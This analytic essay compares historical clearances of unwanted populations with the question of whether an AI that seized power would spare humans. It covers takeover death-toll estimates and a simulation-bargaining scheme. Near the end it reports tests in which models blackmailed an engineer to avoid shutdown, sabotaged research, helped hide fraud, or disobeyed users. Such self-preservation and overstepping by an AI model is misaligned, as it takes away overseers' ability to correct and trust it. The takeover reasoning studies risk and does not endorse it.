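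English landlords removed workers from their land in the late fifteenth and early sixteenth centuries. Around 1500, the landlord of Wharram Percy in Yorkshire evicted the last few families and turned their fields over to sheep. Thomas More complained in *Utopia* in 1516 that sheep were devouring men. Historians dispute how many villages ended this way. Christopher Dyer has argued that many emptied gradually because tenants left for better land elsewhere, and that the sheep often came afterwards. If so, landlords often turned to sheep because they were already short of workers. A landlord who cannot find workers may bind the ones he has, pay them more, or switch to a use of the land that needs few workers.

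The later wave of enclosure turned common land and open fields into private farms. Parliament passed roughly 4,000 enclosure acts, most of them between 1750 and 1830, affecting about a fifth of England. Marx saw enclosure as theft that drove people into the factories. The historian J. D. Chambers replied in 1953 that villages generally kept growing after enclosure, because the new farms needed people to dig ditches, plant hedges and grow more crops. Both can be right, since a family could lose its cow and its grazing rights and still find work on somebody else's farm. People on both sides of the debate about AI cite enclosure. It came before the first lasting rise in living standards for ordinary people anywhere, but many of those who lost their land died poor before that rise reached them.

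The Highland Clearances are a closer test, because the value of the tenants' work changed while the landlords stayed the same. Between about 1807 and 1821, agents for the Countess of Sutherland and her husband evicted thousands of people from the inland glens, sometimes burning the houses, and let the land to sheep farmers. Marx put the number at 15,000, though most modern estimates are lower. The landlords wanted to keep these people on the estate and moved many of them to the coast to fish. The county's population was slightly higher in 1821 than in 1811.

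Landlords further west wanted workers to gather and burn kelp, a seaweed whose ash went into soap and glass. They gave families plots too small to live on, so that the families had to work in the kelp trade. They also supported a law of 1803 that was officially meant to protect passengers but made the passage to America much more expensive. The price of kelp collapsed in the 1820s. After blight destroyed the potato crop in 1846, some landlords who had once tried to stop emigration paid for it. Gordon of Cluny, who owned South Uist and Barra, shipped more than 2,000 people to Canada, some of them by force.

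This fits the argument about useless subjects, but in the 1880s the small tenants, called crofters, refused to pay rent and fought the police on Skye. Newspapers took up their cause, and many crofters had just gained the vote. In 1886 Parliament gave them security against eviction, when their work was worth very little to the landowners.

### Colonies that wanted land

The historian Patrick Wolfe distinguished sharply between exploiting people and removing them. Some colonies lived off native labour, but in settler colonies the newcomers wanted the land and tried to replace the people on it. In *Settler colonialism and the elimination of the native*, Wolfe (2006) explains that settlers both dissolve native society and build a new one in its place. He called this a logic of elimination but distinguished it from genocide. Settlers could also eliminate a people as a people by expelling them,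 or by taking their children and raising them as whites.

In the American South, Native people were removed from their land while enslaved people were kept as workers. Around 1830, the United States uprooted some 70,000 Choctaws, Creeks, Cherokees, Seminoles and Chickasaws, and white settlers moved hundreds of thousands of slaves onto land in the region to grow cotton. Wolfe (2013) writes in *The Settler Complex* that slave owners preserved their slaves carefully, "albeit not kindly". Although the country banned the import of slaves in 1808, the enslaved population grew from about 1.2 million in 1810 to nearly 4 million in 1860, while the Native population shrank.

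In *The Sun is big*, Yudkowsky points out that Native Americans' labour was not necessarily worth more than the land they lived on. Wolfe's account adds that settlers usually tried to put native people to work first. They gave up because disease killed so many, and because workers in their own country could slip away to relatives who would hide them. Native people were still acceptable workers elsewhere. Planters shipped Fijians to Queensland to cut sugar cane, while planters in Fiji brought in workers from South Asia. Settlers could therefore remove people whose labour was still useful if other workers were easier to control. An obedient machine would be easier to control than anyone, so people could lose their protection some time before their work became worthless.

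The cattle stations of northern Australia were an exception for as long as their owners needed local workers. Aboriginal stockmen worked there for rations and very low wages, and their families stayed on their own land. In 1966 Gurindji stockmen went on strike for equal pay. An industrial tribunal awarded equal wages from the end of 1968, and many station owners then dismissed their stockmen and made the families leave. Historians disagree about how much the award contributed to the removals, since the owners were already putting up fences and using helicopters to muster cattle. Either way, families who had been able to stay on their land because of their work had to leave when the owners could manage without them.

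Schayegh (2024), in *Settler colonial studies*, objects that scholars of Wolfe's school mostly study places where settlers became the majority and gained independence, chiefly the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. If researchers pick cases because elimination largely succeeded, they will find that settlers eliminate. Schayegh adds that exploitation and elimination overlap so much in practice that a single event can look like either. In South Africa, for example, the Natives Land Act of 1913 limited African land ownership to about 7% of the country, while white farmers and mine owners relied on African labour. But Acemoglu and Wolitzky cite research showing that Europeans were more likely to set up forced-labour systems where the native population was dense, which suggests the distinction is real even if few colonies fit it perfectly.

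### People left alone

North Sentinel Island, in the Bay of Bengal, is about the size of Manhattan. Its inhabitants, who probably number between 50 and 200, shoot arrows at visitors. They killed two fishermen in 2006 and an American missionary in 2018. India claims the island but collects no taxes there and bans outsiders from coming within several kilometres. Indian officials used to visit and leave coconuts on the beach, but stopped in the 1990s, partly for fear of bringing in diseases.

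The islanders have no labour, goods or taxes that India needs, and the island has no natural harbour. Their neighbours, the Great Andamanese, had just as little to offer the British, but they lived around a good harbour, where Britain built a prison colony in 1858. Disease killed most of the several thousand Great Andamanese, and about fifty remain today. The comparison suggests that living somewhere nobody wanted protected the Sentinelese more than their arrows did.

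India also chooses to protect the Sentinelese, which helps them keep their island. A modern navy could take it within hours, and indifference alone would not keep out a hotel company, which would probably want the beaches.

Rulers may also leave a people alone only until they want its land. When the United States expelled the Cherokees in 1838, it sent them to what is now Oklahoma, which few settlers then wanted, and promised that the land would be theirs. In 1889 the government opened part of the territory to settlers, and by 1907 it had broken up most of the tribes' common land and made Oklahoma a state. On Great Nicobar, south of the Andamans, a few hundred Shompen people lived largely undisturbed until India chose the island for a container port, a project the government approved in 2022.

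### How well the cases fit

The table sorts these cases by whether rulers or landowners wanted people's labour, and whether they had another use for the land.

| | Another use for the land | No other use for the land |
|---|---|---|
| **Wanted the labour** | Moved people aside but kept them nearby: Sutherland before the 1820s, South Africa after 1913 | Bound people to the land: Russia, Bohemia, Estonia |
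| **Did not want the labour** | Cleared people off: the Hebrides after 1846, the American South in the 1830s | Ignored people: North Sentinel Island, Oklahoma before 1889 |

The evidence for the pattern is strongest where the same people moved from one box of the table to another, as the Hebrideans, the Australian stockmen and the Cherokees did. Their treatment could change without any change in their character or culture. But it is easy to choose examples that fit a table with four boxes, and several important cases don't fit.

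England after the Black Death belongs in the top right box, but its peasants became freer by bargaining with lords who wanted their scarce labour. The crofters of 1886 belong in the bottom left, yet they won the right to stay. Both groups had some power that the table leaves out.

Other rulers removed people whose work they needed. Between 1609 and 1614 Spain expelled about 300,000 Moriscos, the descendants of Muslims who had converted to Christianity. The king acted for religious reasons and because he feared a revolt. Nobles in Valencia protested that they would lose their tenants, and many did. Nazi Germany murdered millions of Jews out of hatred, even though its factories were badly short of workers.

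Caribbean sugar planters badly wanted labour, yet they worked people to death. Traders landed roughly a million enslaved Africans in Jamaica and shipped some on to other colonies, but only about 310,000 enslaved people were living there when Britain abolished slavery in 1834. Disease and the work itself killed many. A planter who could buy a grown man for less than it cost to raise a child had little reason to care whether the people he owned lived long or had children. After Britain banned the slave trade in 1807, planters took more interest in keeping enslaved people alive and in their having children.

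This goes against the idea that rulers keep useful people alive. Like the Gulf's migrant workers, the slaves were useful but easy to replace. The family on the manor was safe from starvation partly because the lord could not easily replace it. An AI that still needed human labor but expected robots to take over within a few years might likewise work people to death, because it would gain nothing from keeping them alive after that.

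### What changes when the ruler has machines

Every landowner who removed people still needed others. Sheep farmers hired shepherds, cotton planters bought slaves, and settler colonies were always short of settlers. Landowners therefore removed only one group at a time. AI is more dangerous than this history suggests, because machines that could do all the work would lift that limit. A ruler who wanted land would then have no economic reason to let anyone stay on it.

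Resistance used to make removal difficult. The United States fought the Seminoles in Florida for seven years from 1835, lost about 1,500 soldiers, and gave up with a few hundred Seminoles still in the swamps. People could not resist a superintelligence like that, which again makes the outlook worse. But fear was a motive for many removals. Settlers wanted Native people gone partly because they feared raids, and Spain's king thought the Moriscos might help a Turkish invasion. A ruler with nothing to fear from people has one less motive to get rid of them.

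Moral objections also mattered, though they were usually not enough to prevent removal. The House of Representatives passed the Indian Removal Act in 1830 by 102 votes to 97, after a petition campaign against it, and three switched votes would have defeated it. A single AI that gave no weight to people would have no such dissenting minority. If human owners ruled through obedient AI, some of them might still object, but there would be no soldiers who could refuse the order.

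An AI would also lack the hatreds that drove people to expel or murder workers they needed. In this respect, people would fare better under an indifferent AI than the historical record suggests, but not necessarily under a human tyrant who commanded one.

Whether a ruler removes people depends largely on which land it wants. Settlers and sheep farmers needed food and wool, so they wanted fields and pasture, where people already lived. Machines don't need rain or good soil, so an AI that began in the deserts might leave most people alone for a while, as India leaves the Sentinelese alone. But it might later want their land too, as settlers did in Oklahoma about fifty years after the United States moved Native Americans there.

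Evicted people often had somewhere to go. Highlanders went to Glasgow or Nova Scotia, and English villagers found work in towns. Thousands of Cherokees died on the way to Oklahoma or soon after arriving, but most of the nation survived. Some Highland landlords paid for their tenants' passage and told themselves they were doing them a favour. If one ruler controlled the whole planet and wanted most of it, the people he evicted would have no other country to go to, and he would have to feed them somewhere else or let them die. That would make removal far deadlier than most past clearances. It might also make a human ruler hesitate, because he could no longer pretend that the people he evicted would be all right.

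## Whether a little concern for humans would be enough to spare them

A ruler with no use for people would still let them live if it cared about them even slightly more than about the resources it would give up by doing so. For a superintelligence with a whole solar system to use, those resources might be a very small share of the total. Some writers think this creates a fair chance that such an AI would ignore people or keep them, while others think it makes almost no difference to humanity's chances.

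### The price of a little sunlight

Suppose an AI surrounds the sun with collectors but leaves a gap so that light still reaches the Earth. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky compares the light it would give up with the sun's whole output. The Earth's share is the area of its disc divided by the area of a sphere around the sun at the Earth's distance:

πR² / 4πD² = R² / 4D²

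The Earth's radius is about 6,400 kilometres and its distance from the sun is about 150 million kilometres, so it receives about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the sun's light. Bernard Arnault, who owns much of the luxury-goods company LVMH, had about $170 billion when Yudkowsky wrote. The same share of his fortune is $77, which he wouldn't notice losing, but he doesn't give that amount to everyone who wants it.

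Yudkowsky argues that a low price is not a reason to buy something. An AI that left the gap would have slightly less energy for its goals, so it would need a reason to leave it. If Arnault bought random things for $77 each, he would run out of money after about 2.2 billion purchases, and any particular request would probably not be among them.

Yudkowsky adds that an AI that cared about people would not need much of the solar system to keep them alive. Eight billion human bodies run on about 800 gigawatts, less than 1/200,000 of the sunlight that hits the Earth. Growing their food takes far more, but still only a fraction of the sunlight the Earth receives.

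Several readers replied that Arnault was a bad example. He has given tens of millions of dollars to charity, so anyone who expected him to spare a little for the less fortunate would have been right. People would also be asking the AI to let them keep what they already had, which is easier to grant than a gift. Yudkowsky had said he was not claiming that Arnault never did any good, only that wealth helps nobody unless its owner wants to help. He is right, but Arnault's giving shows why it still matters how little an AI would have to give up to spare people. Rich people act on many faint wishes because it costs them so little, and an AI might do the same if it had even a faint concern for people.

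### How faint a wish would do

Paul Christiano made this argument in 2023, in his comments on Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?* He thought an AI takeover had "more like a 50% than a 99% chance" of killing billions of people. He guessed that an AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources by killing everyone. If so, even a tiny preference about whether people lived would outweigh the gain.

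An AI that spared people would lose resources mostly through delay, because distant galaxies are moving out of reach. The region an AI could ever reach extends roughly 16.5 billion light years and shrinks by about one light year every year. An AI delayed by a year would therefore lose about one part in 5 billion of the volume, and one delayed by the month or so that Christiano expected would lose about a twelfth of that.

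Let c be the fraction of its resources that an AI would lose by sparing people, and w the largest fraction it would give up to have them survive. It spares them if

w > c

A trillionth of the world's yearly income is about $100, and people give up more than a trillionth of their resources for all kinds of things. Christiano's examples include protecting the environment, helping aliens, and honouring gods that people are fairly sure don't exist. He argued that minds acquire preferences in a messy way, and that an AI could easily end up caring a little about the civilisation that made it. He could see someone putting the chance of this as low as 50%, but not as low as 10%.

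An AI might also have a faint preference that harms people, such as a slight dislike of them or a desire to turn the Earth in particular into a giant data centre. Christiano thought that preferences like these and a weak AI's need to defeat people were each more likely to cause mass death than pure indifference. He ranked war between AIs, in which even a short delay could mean defeat, first.

An impatient AI would also give up more by sparing humans. If it valued next year's goods 5% less than this year's, a month's delay would reduce the value of everything it stood to gain by about 0.4%. That loss is about four million times larger than a billionth, so a faint concern for humans would no longer be enough to spare them.

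Soares agreed with more of this than his title suggests. He thought it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something rather like humans, but expected it to build an improved version instead of keeping the originals. He pointed out that people who want to preserve nature might well change it to stop wild animals from suffering. He also said he had not thought much about whether humans might end up in a zoo or on a spare asteroid, because humanity would already have lost nearly all of the future he cared about. Carl Shulman answered that most people care far more about whether they and their families will be killed.

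Yudkowsky and Soares develop the objection in *Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?*, a supplement to their book. Suppose an AI has a billion small preferences, and one of them is for free people to get what they want. It might grant every wish, including the first wish for everyone to die. It might count nearly all animals as people and build a paradise for nematode worms, the most numerous of them. It might hold humanity to the values of the 2020s forever. They offer these as illustrations, not forecasts, to argue that few ways of caring about people would lead to a future people would want.

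This argument is convincing for an AI that wants the world to contain the best possible people, because it would see room for improvement in the existing ones. It is less convincing for an AI that wants to avoid harming whoever is already there. One commenter on Soares's post thought AIs trained on human writing might well pick up that second attitude. Such an AI wouldn't want to create humans if there were none, but it would avoid harming the ones it found, as people occasionally do when they build around an anthill.

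### Estimates of how many people would die

In September 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research estimated that if misaligned AIs took over, about half of the people alive would die, averaging over the possible outcomes, and humanity would have about a 25% chance of going extinct. He called his notes low-effort and the subject very speculative. The estimates are his own judgements and aren't based on measurements.

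He began with industrial growth, which he thought would kill everyone if the AIs had no motive to prevent it. He gave an 85% chance that they would have at least a small motive, and about a 20% chance that a small motive would not be enough, for instance because the AIs were impatient or in an industrial race. Together these gave roughly a 70% chance that the AIs would have some concern for people and that it would be enough to spare them. He raised this estimate slightly because some AIs might care a good deal about people and others might not want to grow fast. He made rougher guesses about two other causes.

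| Cause | Chance that it kills everyone | Wider toll |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial growth | 15% | 25% chance that a large share of people die |
| AI that wants to kill people or change them drastically | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths |
| The takeover itself, if industry does not kill everyone | 5% | about 25% of people die on average |

The chances of extinction add up to about 25%. In the other 75% of cases, he expected about 35% of people to die, so the average toll is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35, or about half of all people.

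How much concern would be enough depends on what counts as keeping people alive. Greenblatt estimated that protecting the whole Earth would take less than a billionth of an AI's resources, and that scanning people's brains and running them as software might take a trillionth. An AI with very faint concern for humans might therefore boil the oceans and keep people in shelters. He counted scanning someone's brain as death only if that person would object to it on reflection, and many people probably would.

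In a comment on Soares's post, he first gave a 50% chance that an AI that had taken over would kill more than 99% of people. He later lowered his estimate to about a third, and then to around 20%.

The result depends most on Greenblatt's 85% estimate of the chance that an AI would care at least a little about humans. A reader of Greenblatt's notes put that chance at no more than 10–15%, arguing that if engineers had managed to make an AI care about people in the right way, it probably would not have seized power from them. Replacing 85% with 15% cuts the chance that concern exists and is enough from about 70% to 12%. The argument has some force, because a takeover is evidence about the AI's values. But an AI could care a little about people's lives and still take over because it cared much more about something else, as human conquerors have often done.

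Another critic disagreed with how the estimate distributed the possible outcomes, and expected either very few deaths or nearly complete extinction. The critic argued that people would resist as machines heated the oceans, and would either stop the AI early or give it a reason to kill them all. In a crisis, a city's hospitals and power stations keep people alive, but deaths rise steeply once those services fail. The critic compared this with airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody, while about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board. The critic expected about 89% of people to die if an AI took over.

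That seems plausible for a struggle in which neither side could stop early. However, human conquests have often stopped short of extermination. The United States killed or displaced a great many Native Americans, but the survivors have millions of descendants. An AI that had won might likewise stop killing once people could no longer threaten it, especially if it had never particularly wanted them dead.

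In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, Yudkowsky and Soares consider it "overwhelmingly more likely" that AI would kill everyone, though they give no percentage. They compare survival to a miracle cure for someone who has drunk poison. The gap between their view and Greenblatt's 25% comes mostly from different guesses about what training puts into an AI, which researchers can study.

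### Whether somebody else might pay

An AI that cared nothing for people might still spare them if somebody else would reward it for doing so. It might expect to meet aliens who liked humans and would trade for some. Matolcsi (2024) makes a stranger proposal in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*. If humanity built a safe superintelligence, it could later run many convincing simulations of societies like ours, watch what the AIs in them did after taking over, and give ten real planets to each one that had left people alone. A newly powerful AI could not tell whether it was in such a simulation. By sparing people, it would lose one planet if its world was real and gain ten if it wasn't, so an AI that only wanted planets should spare them if it thought the chance of being in one of these simulations was above 1 in 11. Soares replied that humanity might have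 almost no chance of building a safe superintelligence, and so of ever giving the reward, and that people who did succeed might prefer to use their planets for something else. Matolcsi says he would give the reward. The reasoning is coherent, but nobody knows what probability a superintelligence would assign to being in such a simulation, or whether it would reason this way at all.

### What tests of trained AI show

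When Yudkowsky first wrote about an AI using people's atoms, researchers had no general-purpose AI to examine. Today's models learn from vast amounts of human writing, and companies then train them to behave well. Researchers can test whether the models still behave well in situations the training did not cover, though this is not quite the same as testing for concern for humans.

In 2025 Anthropic reported that models from several companies would sometimes blackmail an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company tried to fix this. Researchers tested a model in three scenarios where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame somebody for a crime, and before the new training it did so 22% of the time on average. Training it on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which an AI behaved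 well only reduced the rate to 15%. When the AI in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%.

They then tried examples in which the AI faced no temptation itself but advised a person with an ethical dilemma. This worked as well as the best training on the scenarios themselves and took about one twenty-eighth as much text. Stories about admirable AIs also helped, even though they had nothing to do with blackmail. These results are encouraging because they suggest a model can apply what it learns about right and wrong from giving advice to its own actions.

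The same research shows how fragile this can be. An earlier version of Claude misbehaved much more often in a test when the scenario gave the AI a different name, as if its good conduct belonged partly to a character it was playing. Kutasov and colleagues say that they cannot rule out their models doing serious harm in some situations, and that nobody has yet solved the problem of aligning a superintelligence.

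In *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, Jaipersaud and Creager (November 2026) come closer to measuring how much weight a model gives to harm. They first asked an older open model, Qwen2.5-32B, to compare pairs of goals by which would be worse to lose, and pairs of harms, from minor disruptions up to 100 deaths, by which was more severe. This gave them one scale for goals and another for harms. Then they made the model choose between doing a harm to save a goal and refusing and losing the goal. Simply adding the two scales together explained over half of the variation in its choices. The model was more willing to do harm when the goal was more important and less willing when the harm was worse.

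In a superintelligence, this pattern could be good or bad for people. An AI that weighs harm against its goals is the kind Christiano has in mind, and it would spare people if doing so interfered little with those goals. But it would harm them if its goal seemed important enough, as it would to an AI fighting a rival. The study covers only one model, which is far weaker than those of late 2026.

Jaipersaud and Creager also found that a low rate of harm does not always mean that a model refused. In their more realistic tests, where the model had to find the facts in a mailbox, it did little harm mostly because it never got as far as either doing the harm or refusing.

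Frontier models still misbehave in tests designed to elicit misbehavior. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports that some models secretly sabotaged experiments in simulated jobs or helped a user hide fraud. One model sometimes disobeyed the user by warning the fraud's victims, so concern for people can also be a reason for an AI to disobey them.

Later training may also weaken concern. *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) reports that a small model that had learned compassion for animals lost much of it when it was later trained to be helpful. Companies give nearly all their chatbots this kind of training. The result may not apply to larger models or to concern for people, but animals can't complain to the company, and people might one day be in the same position.

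All of these tests involve AIs that people can switch off. Yudkowsky notes that we can't infer that someone doesn't want to do a thing if they have never had the chance to do it, and no chatbot has had the chance to take the solar system. Still, the research makes it harder to believe that a trained AI would have no concern for people. It is much weaker evidence that this concern would last as the AI grew more powerful and began to redesign itself.

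### Whether concern would last

Even if the first AI to take power were kind, its successors might not be. *Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades* (2025) grants several hopeful assumptions, including that early AIs are fairly nice and that there is an agreement to protect the Earth. It still concludes that most ordinary humans would probably die or die out within 10 to 80 years. AIs can copy and modify themselves quickly, and those that grab the most resources will leave the most copies. Once they have used up the rest of the solar system, they will be tempted to use the Earth too.

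How fast ruthless AIs catch up with kind ones should depend on how much kindness slows growth. Suppose one AI in a million is ruthless, and the kind ones grow 1% more slowly in each round of growth because they look after people. The ruthless ones catch up after about 1,400 rounds. If kindness slows growth by only a billionth, they need about 14 billion rounds. So if kindness takes as few resources as Christiano assumes, that also protects kind AIs from their competitors. The danger is greatest early on, when AIs still do most of their building on Earth and looking after people takes a noticeable share of their resources.

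Concern for humans could also fade for reasons unrelated to cost, just as human values have often changed over a few generations. The essay argues that AIs that cared about humans would have to prevent this by agreeing on permanent safeguards while they were still in charge. It concludes that they probably could, but that they might have to act within about a year, because many generations of AIs could pass in that time.

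### Living at a ruler's pleasure

*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* considers it a likely outcome that, if AI development continues on its present course, AIs' concern for humans will last and people will live well. It suggests that AIs might feel about humanity as people would feel about a civilisation of intelligent octopuses, which we would hardly want to wipe out if we could save it safely and with few resources. AIs would also have no reason to treat people as farmers treat hens, because they would want nothing that people produced. People might then live as well as their small share of resources allowed.

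That share would stay small. The essay estimates that a civilisation from Earth could reach about 4 billion galaxies, and people would get only a fraction of one. No human, however enhanced, could grow to match the AIs in charge, because that would take more matter than people had. One commenter thought the arrangement precarious, because AIs that valued people slightly less would let them die out, while AIs that valued them slightly more would give them some real power.

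The philosopher Robert Sparrow thinks even a secure version of this would be a disaster. *Friendly AI will still be our master* (Sparrow, 2023) starts from a 1970 remark by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky that, if we were lucky, computers might decide to keep us as pets. Sparrow writes that "the pets of kind owners are still pets." He draws on Philip Pettit, a philosopher in the republican tradition, which defines freedom as not having a master. On Pettit's account, one party dominates another if it can interfere in the other's choices whenever it likes, without having to consider the other's interests, even if it never does interfere.

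Sparrow argues that even if an AI interfered only after listening to what people wanted, that would not be enough unless they could also stop it when they disagreed. Citizens can tolerate a powerful government because they can overthrow it as a last resort, but nobody could overthrow a superintelligence. The same objection applies to a kind human dictator with obedient machines. Sparrow also uses Pettit's "eyeball test" of whether people can look one another in the eye without fear or flattery. People who depended on an AI's goodwill would have good reason to flatter it, as dogs and cats try to please whoever feeds them.

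The argument is harder to apply to an AI that could never want to harm people, a case that Sparrow admits stretches republican ideas to their limits. He doubts that anyone could build such an AI, and warns that its fixed idea of what is good for people might come to differ from theirs. *Permanent Disempowerment* instead compares a superintelligence to the laws of physics, which people obey in everything they do, though nobody thinks physics coerces them. A superintelligence might set the limits of human life in a similar way while leaving people's decisions to them. Sparrow could answer that a superintelligence, unlike physics, could decide to change those limits.

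His standard is demanding. Many people already depend on governments they have no realistic way to remove, and they would not say that their lives were worthless or that a kind ruler was no better than a cruel one. Most would surely rather be a superintelligence's pets than be dead. But he is right that asking only whether the AI will be friendly leaves out the question of who will be in charge.

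If an AI spared humans, they might still have their own politics. India leaves the Sentinelese to run their own affairs, and an AI might do the same for everyone on Earth while forbidding them to build another superintelligence. If it enforced this by banning advanced computers, people would have to do their own farming and building again, and would need one another's work. They could hold elections and collect taxes as they do now, but a strongman could also seize the best land and make his neighbours farm it for him. In one future that Yudkowsky and Soares imagine, an AI stores people as software and leaves them alone, and the first to master their new surroundings become permanent dictators. An AI that wanted only to keep humanity alive would have no reason to stop them.
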